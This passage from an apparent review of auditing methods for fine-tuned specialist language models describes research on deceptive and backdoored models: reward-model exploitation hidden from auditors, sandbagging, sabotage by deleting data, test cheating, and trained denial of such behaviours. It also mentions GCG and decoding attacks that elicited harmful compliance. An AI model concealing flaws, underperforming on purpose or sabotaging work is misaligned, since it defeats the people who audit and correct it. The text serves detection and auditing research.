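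Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked beyond medicine. They compared public fine-tunes of two small models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish model weights, with their base models on 15 benchmarks. The table gives the changes in percentage points for ten of them. The safety score is the share of harmful prompts that a model does not comply with, and a wrongful refusal is a refusal of a harmless prompt.

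| Fine-tune | Base family | Safety score | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | +0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | +1.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | −12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | −10.3 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | +0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | +9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | +18.6 |
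| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | +0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | +29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group. This overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because the average includes the base Llama-3.2-1B, which had no instruction training, and a model whose maker removed its refusals. Without those two, the average loss is 3.3 points, and without Aegis-SFT-DPO as well, it is 1.1. The Qwen group had no average loss. These figures also don't show how common safety loss is, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

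The last row shows why a tester should measure both columns. Qwen3-1.7B-FC complied with far fewer harmful prompts than its base model but also refused far more harmless ones, so at least part of its apparent safety gain probably came from refusing more prompts of both kinds.

Han and Takahashi also measured how far fine-tuning had turned each model's refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This internal measurement correlated only weakly with the safety losses in the output tests. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points of safety although its refusal direction had barely moved, so a regulator who accepted this measurement in place of output tests would have passed the model.

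Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data and gave them 200 harmful requests to isolate the effect of the training. One model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning. For the other two, failures to refuse rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model, field and data condition, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was in Google's Gemma-2 2B after medical training, from 3 requests in 200 to about 24.

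An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B, after training on legal text, answered 70% of the harmful requests. The corrected figure is 10%. The scoring program searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model often wrote "I can't" with a curly one, so those refusals were missed. The second version still includes the old numbers in a leftover second conclusion, so they may well keep circulating. Simple mistakes can distort the results of output tests, although anyone who read a few dozen of the replies would have noticed this one.

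The failure rate also depends on the strength of the attack. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a public medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-chat with 100 plainly harmful prompts, and no attack succeeded. When they left out the usual chat formatting and manipulated how the model picks each word, 18.4% of attacks succeeded. With GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to the prompt, the rate was 31%. These figures are for the specialist alone, so they do not measure how the medical training affected safety, but they show that a model with a perfect score on plain requests can still fail under stronger attacks. All of this evidence is behavioural, although GCG needs the model's weights.

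Fine-tuning does not always reduce safety performance. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to detect violations of Chinese financial regulations, then tested it on eight general safety benchmarks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. FinGuard averaged 81.0 on users' queries and 82.4 on models' responses, compared with 79.2 and 79.6 for its base model. But FinGuard is a classifier, so these scores measure how well it recognises unsafe text, not whether it would refuse a harmful request itself. Its financial training task was also very similar to the task in the benchmarks. Dou and colleagues did not test it against general jailbreaks.

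None of these studies offers a way to predict from a specialist model's field whether the model has become less safe. A deployer has to test the specialist and compare it with its base model. Comparing refusals requires only query access to both.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were clearly bad, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

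The researchers found this by asking the model questions. They didn't need its activations, though later work has looked there for the cause. But they needed a reason to ask a coding model about humans and AI, and someone testing it for a software firm might never ask about them. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it also gave the bad answers only when the trigger was present.

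Surveys of released models do not show how often ordinary, well-meant fine-tunes become misaligned in this way, because they mostly measure compliance with harmful requests, and the models trained on insecure code still refused most of those. A specialist could therefore pass a refusal benchmark and still be misaligned. The two control models offer some reassurance, since neither developed the problem. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users who asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. However, two controls are not enough to estimate a rate for thousands of medical, legal and financial models trained on data of uneven quality.

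Measuring the rate of emergent misalignment would not be especially difficult. Researchers could ask several hundred public fine-tunes and their base models the same few dozen open-ended questions, then count the answers that got worse after fine-tuning. Until someone does this, claims that it is either common or negligible in commercial specialists are guesses.

### Shortcuts

Refusal tests don't detect when a model gives right answers for bad reasons. The best-documented recent cases involve hospital notes. Researchers trained the models for study, and no hospital was using them.

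In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a clinical language model to predict whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 cases at one centre, 438 of them next-day discharges. They had already used timestamps to exclude notes written too late. To see which words the model relied on, they used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the prediction changes. Words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" ranked near the top. Staff often write phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation, so the model was partly repeating a decision the staff had already made.

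SHAP needs only repeated queries to the model, so an auditor with black-box access could have found the same thing.

Cho and colleagues then masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model, leaving the test notes unchanged. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and the share of next-day discharges that the model identified fell from 68% to 57%. But its probabilities became more accurate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, improved from 0.093 to 0.071 (lower is better). This improvement seems worth the declines in the other two measures if the masked words were leaks, though Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some may have reflected legitimate planning. They also did not try masking random words, so the improvement might have come from masking in general. A standard model that used only structured records, such as procedure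 codes and age, reached an AUROC of 0.95, so there is little reason to deploy either version of the notes model.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, started from the activations instead. Their models read discharge notes from intensive-care patients and predicted who would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data held 49,832 notes and about 1,830 deaths. Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, had a language model label the features three times, and kept a list, A, of those that it labelled every time as unrelated to mortality and as artefacts of either formatting or de-identification. These included features for line breaks and for the placeholders that replace patients' names. Their method, CAST, subtracts those features from the activations during fine-tuning:

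h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over every feature j in A

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ its direction.

With one encoder, ClinicalBERT, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. When Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of each kind of feature, predictions improved without the artefacts and got worse without the features related to mortality. This causal evidence suggests that the model had been relying on artefacts that made its predictions worse. However, no clinician checked the labels, and with the same type of autoencoder, the AUROC rose in only three of the four main set-ups and fell slightly in the fourth.

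Mu and Chen also deleted the visible artefacts from the notes before training. In the ClinicalBERT set-up above, that alone brought the AUROC to 0.855, nearly all of the gain, but in the other three set-ups it lowered the AUROC. The autoencoder therefore did add something, though an engineer who had read a few of the notes could have thought of line breaks and placeholders without it.

Well-designed output tests can expose a shortcut too. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a small model to act as a purchasing agent in a simulation, where it had to withdraw planned actions that were no longer justified. Untuned models agreed with the correct policy 45% to 63% of the time, and the fine-tuned ones 77% to 92%. Abouzahra then separately tested actions that had lost one justification but should have gone ahead because they still had another. One fine-tuned model wrongly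 withdrew 26 of 34. It may have learned to withdraw whenever an event mentioned something the action depended on, although the outputs alone can't confirm that. Models whose training data included such cases made at most one of these errors. Each version was trained only once, so the comparison only suggests a cause, but the separate test clearly showed a fault that was not visible in the overall score.

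### Whether outside data would have caught the shortcuts

The usual remedy for shortcuts is to test a model on data from somewhere else. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known medical example. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that models with excellent scores at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were often detecting artefacts specific to a hospital, such as the presence of medical devices. They also found that such models failed when tested in new hospitals. Outside data would therefore have exposed the problem without an examination of the models' internals. It would not have identified the cause, because a drop in accuracy at a second hospital might equally come from older patients or a different scanner. Biecek and colleagues suggest that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, might have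 revealed the artefacts earlier.

Testing on outside data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. Staff at most hospitals presumably write "home tomorrow" when they expect to discharge a patient the next day, so Cho and colleagues' original model might have scored just as well at a second hospital by using the same shortcut. A better test would use notes written before anyone had discussed discharge, or hide the suspect words and measure the effect. Both are behavioural tests, but a tester needs to suspect the words first, and in this case the suspicion came from SHAP.

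The mortality models are an intermediate case. Formatting differs between hospitals, so a model that relies on it could do worse elsewhere, but all of Mu and Chen's data came from one hospital. They tested their models on earlier notes from that hospital, which had different templates and came from an older records system. The ordinary ClinicalBERT model's AUROC was 0.826 on those notes and 0.832 on the newer ones. If the model relied on formatting, this test did not show it, and nobody has yet tested the model at another hospital.

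For the cases known so far, a regulator would probably learn more by requiring test data from a second site and a query-based check of which inputs matter than by requiring a sparse autoencoder. These data can be hard to get because they include another hospital's notes and outcomes, but a failure there would show directly that the product does not work for those patients.

### Failures missing from the record

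Output tests exposed nearly all of the failures described here, but they may expose a smaller share of all failures. If a released contract-review model has a backdoor and no tester has typed the trigger, no paper reports it. Researchers also tend to test what is easy to score, which helps explain why there is much more evidence about refusals than about emergent misalignment. Vendors who find a fault in their own product may fix it without telling anyone. Few people have applied internals-based tools to released specialist models, so the short list of failures found that way is weak evidence that the tools find little.

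Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then seeing how many in a second catch carry marks. An auditor could estimate the number of faults in a group of models in a similar way, using two methods. Suppose output tests find 12 faults, internal tools find 10, and six are on both lists. The output tests found six of the ten faults on the internal list, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all faults, the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so both methods missed about four.

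These numbers are invented, and the estimate assumes that faults missed by one auditing method are no harder for the other to find. A backdoor with an unknown trigger could easily escape both, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. Nobody can make even this rough estimate for released specialist models until auditors apply both methods to the same models and publish the faults each one finds. Researchers who plant the flaws themselves don't need to estimate the total because they already know it.

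## Blind audits of models with deliberately planted flaws

In a blind audit, researchers train a flaw into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is or, in some designs, whether there is one. The researchers then count how many flaws the auditors find with each set of tools. This is the most direct way to test whether internal evidence reveals flaws that output tests miss. Results so far conflict, largely because researchers have planted the flaws in different ways.

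### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on the biases and to hide that it did. Four human teams then investigated it, and three discovered the hidden objective.

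The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the game can't show how much of their advantage came from interpretability tools and how much from the data. The tools also depended on the data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the original researchers had trained their SAE on the invented documents, so an auditor without those documents could not have built the same tool. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one team only the weights and another only the data. Until then, the game is a better argument for giving auditors wide access than for requiring internal evidence.

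Black-box methods also had some success on this model. One of them has the model continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant. In the original experiments, 11.4% of these samples revealed something about the reward-model biases. If the samples are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one in a set of 20 will do so.

That method failed on the replica, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The replica had been trained against disclosure and revealed almost nothing. An ordinary SAE, trained without the invented documents, did better. Among the 20 features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, one was also active wherever the model exploited a bias. But this feature was also active on text about chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew which passages to compare it with. They are unsure whether the feature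 would have helped an auditing team.

### AuditBench

Human auditing teams are scarce, and a team can't audit the same model blind twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that do the auditing instead, which also uncovered a model's hidden goal in tests. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used such an agent to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

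Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and each behaviour appears in four models. Two of the four learned it from example conversations that displayed it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. They used a milder method on one model in each pair and a tougher one, which also penalised admissions, on the other.

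The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the auditor prompts the model. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The agent could use these tools directly or through a helper model, which wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them and returned the results.

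| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion through a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling through a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling through a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
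| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper models improved the results because the agent used the tools poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where it could call text completion directly, it never did. When it could prefill the audited model's responses, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

Internal tools helped with some models. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against admissions, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training, the tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a form of steering based on prefilled admissions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall.

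"Black-box" is slightly misleading here, because text completion and user sampling require control over the raw prompt, including the markers that a chat product adds automatically. Neither method requires the model's weights, but a clinic that can only type into a triage tool could not use them. Auditors would need to ask the vendor for raw prompt access.

The 58.0% is also a poor guide to how text completion would perform on a specialist model. On models that had learned from documents, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training and 82.6% after the tougher. Since the four groups are the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. The gap is probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text. A firm that builds a contract-review model usually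 trains it on contracts paired with the desired answers, which don't describe the model's flaws, so the lower figure is more relevant. On models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

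### When a useful tool doesn't help the auditor

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, in one AuditBench behaviour, the model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, an excellent lead, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

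Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they had not engaged in, and the agent spent its time investigating these false leads. The Petri transcripts had a similar effect. Agents that read the transcript summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up on behaviour Petri had flagged.

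An SAE made a large difference in one group of runs, where the planted behaviour was scepticism about particular AI regulations. The agent found this behaviour in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, and in 8 with SAE features about regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion through a helper model. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, while user sampling through a helper model succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

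An auditor could thus comply with a rule requiring an SAE, have the right feature on the screen and still miss the flaw. More capable agents may close part of this gap. Results also depend on how the tools' outputs are presented. The researchers had to filter the SAE and oracle outputs in several stages before the agent could use them, and they say further work could improve the results. AuditBench therefore compares tools as its makers built them in early 2026, and someone may yet build a much better interface for the internals-based tools.

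### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their own hidden behaviours. For their main tests, they fine-tuned roughly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when a user asks for a spelling check. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across all the copies so that any copy with it attached would describe its own behaviour when asked. To audit a new fine-tune of the same base model, the auditor attaches the adapter and asks the model about its behaviour. The auditor needs the model's weights, but the evidence is ordinary text.

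With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their planted behaviour correctly at least once. When the AuditBench agent used the adapter as a tool, it succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But in the revised AuditBench results, text completion through a helper model has a success rate of 58.0%, which reduces the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

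The adapter could be especially useful when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface and hides the purpose of the training. The researchers built nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. Someone reading the training files would have seen only harmless or encrypted text. A summarising program used the adapter's answers to make five guesses about each model, and one of them was right in 57.8% of runs. It identified the behaviour at least once for seven of the nine models, though the adapter's answers never mentioned the cipher. The adapter got the replica of the hidden-objective model to reveal 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective that connected them.

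False alarms are the main obstacle. The adapter tends to describe the behaviours it was trained to report even when a model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that deliberately underperform in tests. It reported some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of answers from these models, but also in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models with other flaws. If an auditor initially thought there was a 2% chance that a model was underperforming, one such answer would raise that to only about 4%.

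The adapter's accuracy also depends on which models it is trained on. In a simpler version of the adapter, adding models with harmless roles to the training set lowered the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, some of its success may come from a general tendency to report harm, which would be a serious problem in a market where most specialists have no planted flaw.

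Building an adapter takes hundreds of deliberately flawed models, but applying it to another fine-tune takes little work. Since many specialists share a few base models, a base model's developer could build one adapter and offer it to everyone who fine-tunes that model. I think this is the most practical idea from these trials, provided someone first measures the adapter's false-alarm rate on ordinary medical and legal fine-tunes.

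### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

A model with a hidden tendency should need less training to display it openly than a model without one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but lets only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters change. Another model scores how strongly the result displays the behaviour, and the auditor calculates

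R = score after training a fraction p ÷ score after training all of them

The auditor then compares R with its value for a control, either a different model or a behaviour that nobody suspects. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if p is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. Useful values of p were usually between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, for example by leaving out an obvious safety warning, and the other never did. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the models in a pair, but limited-parameter fine-tuning at 5% distinguished all five pairs. This is the clearest case in these trials of a method that changes the weights outperforming methods that only query the model. The attacks were a weak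 comparison, though, because they consisted of prefills and changes of persona. Telling the model that its answers would go out unreviewed would have triggered the misbehaviour.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3-14B. The examples did not have to match the planted behaviour exactly. For the model trained to express scepticism of AI regulation, for instance, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. But the base model had received none of the AuditBench training, so some of the difference may be due to fine-tuning in general, and a harmless fine-tune would have been a better control.

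Kane and colleagues also tested flaws that nobody had planted. An earlier search over many prompts had found that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is known to express apparent distress in long conversations, from two models not known to do so.

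An auditor might suspect that a contract-review model overlooks clauses limiting the other party's liability. Without knowing which contracts trigger the problem, the auditor could write 200 examples of such oversights and see how readily the model learns to repeat them. A positive result wouldn't identify the trigger, and an auditor who never thought of liability clauses wouldn't run the test. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses flaws or raises false alarms, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

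### Audits that included sound models

An audit can't test for false alarms if the auditors know that every model is flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) made the task harder by including sound models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, while three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits that might look suspicious.

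The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three sound models and missing one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

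The probes gave a better signal than the black-box methods. They correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tests, but the harmless habits also set them off, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust them. Training worked best. A single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although training sometimes improved sound models as well. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove underperformance, which an auditor can do without knowing whether a model is underperforming. In its summary, the AI Security Institute says the ten detection methods it tested had "mixed success".

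A purely behavioural audit did much better in a different game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two models not trained to sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

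The difference is mainly that Taylor and colleagues' red team built its models to fool the auditors, whereas Treutlein and colleagues did not train theirs to hide anything. Even so, the automated agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear examples for the other two, including some in which the model stated outright that it intended to sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid them. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Any buyer of a specialist model can do the same without access to the weights.

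### How realistic planted flaws are

Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Researchers usually install one distinct behaviour through a short, narrow course of training, which can leave a concentrated trace in the model. An accidental flaw may be spread across many weak habits. The auditors also know that they are taking part in an exercise, and in AuditBench they know that there is a flaw to find.

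In other respects, planted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench trained its models to deny what they do, and a hospital supplier has no reason to do that to a triage model. The discharge model that relied on the word "discharge" was not trained to hide this, and SHAP exposed it with ordinary queries. Results on concealed flaws are most relevant to dishonest suppliers and tampered training data, and they probably understate how easily audits can find an honest firm's mistakes.

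Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that distort the comparison between tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", so they might give no reasons when an auditor asked for them. This made black-box questioning look worse than it would on a normal model. They retrained the models with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then tested the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into the words they would predict. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Damage to a model can therefore make internal tools look worse too.

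Among models with a planted racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias through their activations, but among models with a gender bias, those with better conversational ability revealed less. Because these are correlations, they can't be used to correct the success rates from other trials. They do suggest that a regulator should distrust a tool that has succeeded on only one family of planted flaws.

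### Biased medical models

Wang and colleagues also ran the only one of these trials to use specialist models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions to create 163 models, each with one of three biases. The models with a racial bias preferred low-intensity medication for Asian patients, those with a gender bias diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis, and those with an age bias chose aggressive treatment for young adults.

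The auditor was an AI agent that was told only that it was examining a medical model that might be biased. It received ten of the model's answers and could then ask its own questions for up to 15 turns. A judge model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 against the true bias. In some runs the auditor also had steering towards honesty, SAE features named from clinical notes, or the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce.

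All three internal tools improved the average score for racial bias. In one case, the Jacobian lens raised it from 3.44 to 4.44. The words the lens listed for a question about an Asian patient included "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the agent concluded that the model was underdosing. Without the lens, the agent had reported only that the model's advice was clinically unsound.

Steering lowered the average score on the age-bias model by 0.21. One steered answer mentioned lithium although the patient was taking a different drug. The agent spent an entire run pursuing an imaginary link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and it did not test the patient's age in any of its runs on that model.

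Internal tools therefore helped most with the biases that were easiest to find without them. When the models reasoned step by step, those with a racial bias openly relied on race in 79% of their biased answers, so an auditor could often read the bias in the text. The figure was 44% for gender and only 9% for age. A regulator might want internal evidence of hidden shortcuts like age bias, but the internal tools did not help with that bias.

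A simple output test would have caught all three biases. Wang and colleagues included a model only if it chose the biased answer much more often when the patient belonged to the relevant group. For race and age, the model had to choose it for at least 60% of patients in the group and at most 30% of the others. With 50 questions of each kind, even the smallest allowed gap is about three standard errors, so it would rarely arise by chance. A hospital could run the same check by changing only the patient's age, sex or race and counting how often the answer changes. The agent had a tool for writing such cases, but with black-box access alone it used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average.

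A law firm could test a contract-review model in a similar way by swapping the names of the parties or the order of the clauses. Nobody seems to have run a comparable blind audit on legal models, so the evidence for them comes from AuditBench and the medical trial. Neither tests the case where internal evidence would be most valuable, in which the model relies on something no sensible tester would think to swap, such as a hospital's template for notes. A trial could plant shortcuts of that kind in some specialist models and leave others sound. For a fair comparison, it would also have to give the black-box auditors enough time to run every ordinary swap test before anyone examined the weights.

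## Comparing a specialist with the model it was made from

An auditor who cannot guess what a specialist relies on can start with what fine-tuning changed. Unlike a model trained from scratch, a specialist usually has a base model that other people have already tested, and most of what the two models share comes from that base model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computing that went into the original training, so they expect it mostly to shift the emphasis of behaviour the base model already had.

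A comparison cannot expose a flaw that the specialist inherited, because both models have it. If the base model already contained a backdoor, subtracting one model from the other would cancel it out. So somebody still has to examine the base model separately.

### Weight differences

The most direct comparison subtracts the base model's weights from the specialist's:

ΔW = W_specialist − W_base

This needs no test inputs, only two sets of weights that correspond matrix by matrix. It shows where the numbers moved and how far, but not what the movement does. To find that out, *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), a study from Oracle Health AI and two universities, added the change to the base model in stages and tested each mixture:

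W(t) = W_base + tΔW

At t = 0 this is the base model, at t = 1 it has the specialist's weights, and at t = 0.5 it is halfway between. The study applied the method to two released medical models: MedGemma-4B, which Google made from Gemma 3 4B, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It scored every mixture on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions and calculated

retention = (mixture's score − base score) ÷ (specialist's score − base score)

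MedGemma beat its base model by 8.45 percentage points, or about 153 questions. The rebuilt model, with the whole change applied to the part that processes text, kept about 149 of those 153 (retention 0.974). HuatuoGPT gained 4.53 points, or about 82 questions, and its rebuilt model gained about 97 (retention 1.183). That rebuilt model did slightly better than the specialist, but the 95% interval for retention runs from 0.962 to 1.547, so the excess may be chance.

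Neither number is surprising, because at t = 1 the rebuilt model has nearly all of the specialist's text-processing weights and lacks only parts such as the word embeddings and normalisation settings. A retention near 1 mainly confirms that the study subtracted the right weights. The halfway point is more interesting because half of the change produced about 86% of the medical gain in one pair and 87% in the other.

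The study then tested which part of the model was responsible for the gain. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between words, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which process each word's activations separately. Applying only the changes to the MLP matrices reproduced much of the gain. But these matrices hold most of the weights, so they might reproduce the gain simply because they contain most of the change. As controls, the study used random sets of matrices, ten with the same number of weights as the MLP set and ten with the same total squared change.

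| Part of the change applied | Retention, MedGemma | Retention, HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random set, same number of weights | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random set, same squared change | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| All, then attention undone | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| All, then MLP undone | 0.359 | 0.293 |

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* concludes that no family of components uniquely explains the gain. This is sensible, though the controls are weaker evidence than they look. For MedGemma, the MLP set did worse than one control and better than the other. For HuatuoGPT, it did worse than both. But that model's MLP matrices make up 87.4% of the weights in question, so any random set of that size must be at least 86% MLP. Such a control can show that swapping a few MLP matrices for attention matrices does no harm, but not that the MLP matrices are unimportant.

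One of the HuatuoGPT figures also looks wrong. The attention and MLP changes together make up the whole change, so undoing the attention change should leave only the MLP change, and the two rows should match. Both are 0.699 for MedGemma, but for HuatuoGPT they are 1.024 and 0.756, a difference of about 22 questions.

For an engineer who wants to use such an audit for repairs, reverting one family of components is not a usable fix. Both specialists did worse than their base models on some non-medical tests. Undoing the MLP changes recovered 59% of those losses for MedGemma and 99% for HuatuoGPT, but it also removed most of the medical gain.

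By its own account, the study measures change on a benchmark, not clinical reliability. Its questions were text-only and multiple-choice, and some may have been in the models' training data. A hospital could use a weight comparison to check whether a vendor's "minor update" was minor, or to decide what to retest, but these results don't show whether MedGemma gives safe advice.

### Activation differences

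Comparing activations brings the auditor closer to what the specialist learned. The auditor runs the same text through both models and subtracts:

δ = h_specialist − h_base

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, made this comparison on 10,000 samples of web text. They averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). These averages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text had nothing to do with it.

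The researchers read the average differences in two main ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they insert the average difference into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it has just received, and record which tokens it produces. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". In the second, they steer the model with the average difference while it answers an ordinary request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

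Minder and colleagues tested 33 deliberately altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had become misaligned after training on bad advice, and others had learned to hide a word in a guessing game or to prefer cats. An AI agent received the Patchscope and steering results and could send five prompts to both the altered model and its base. The agent then described the fine-tuning, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

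| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
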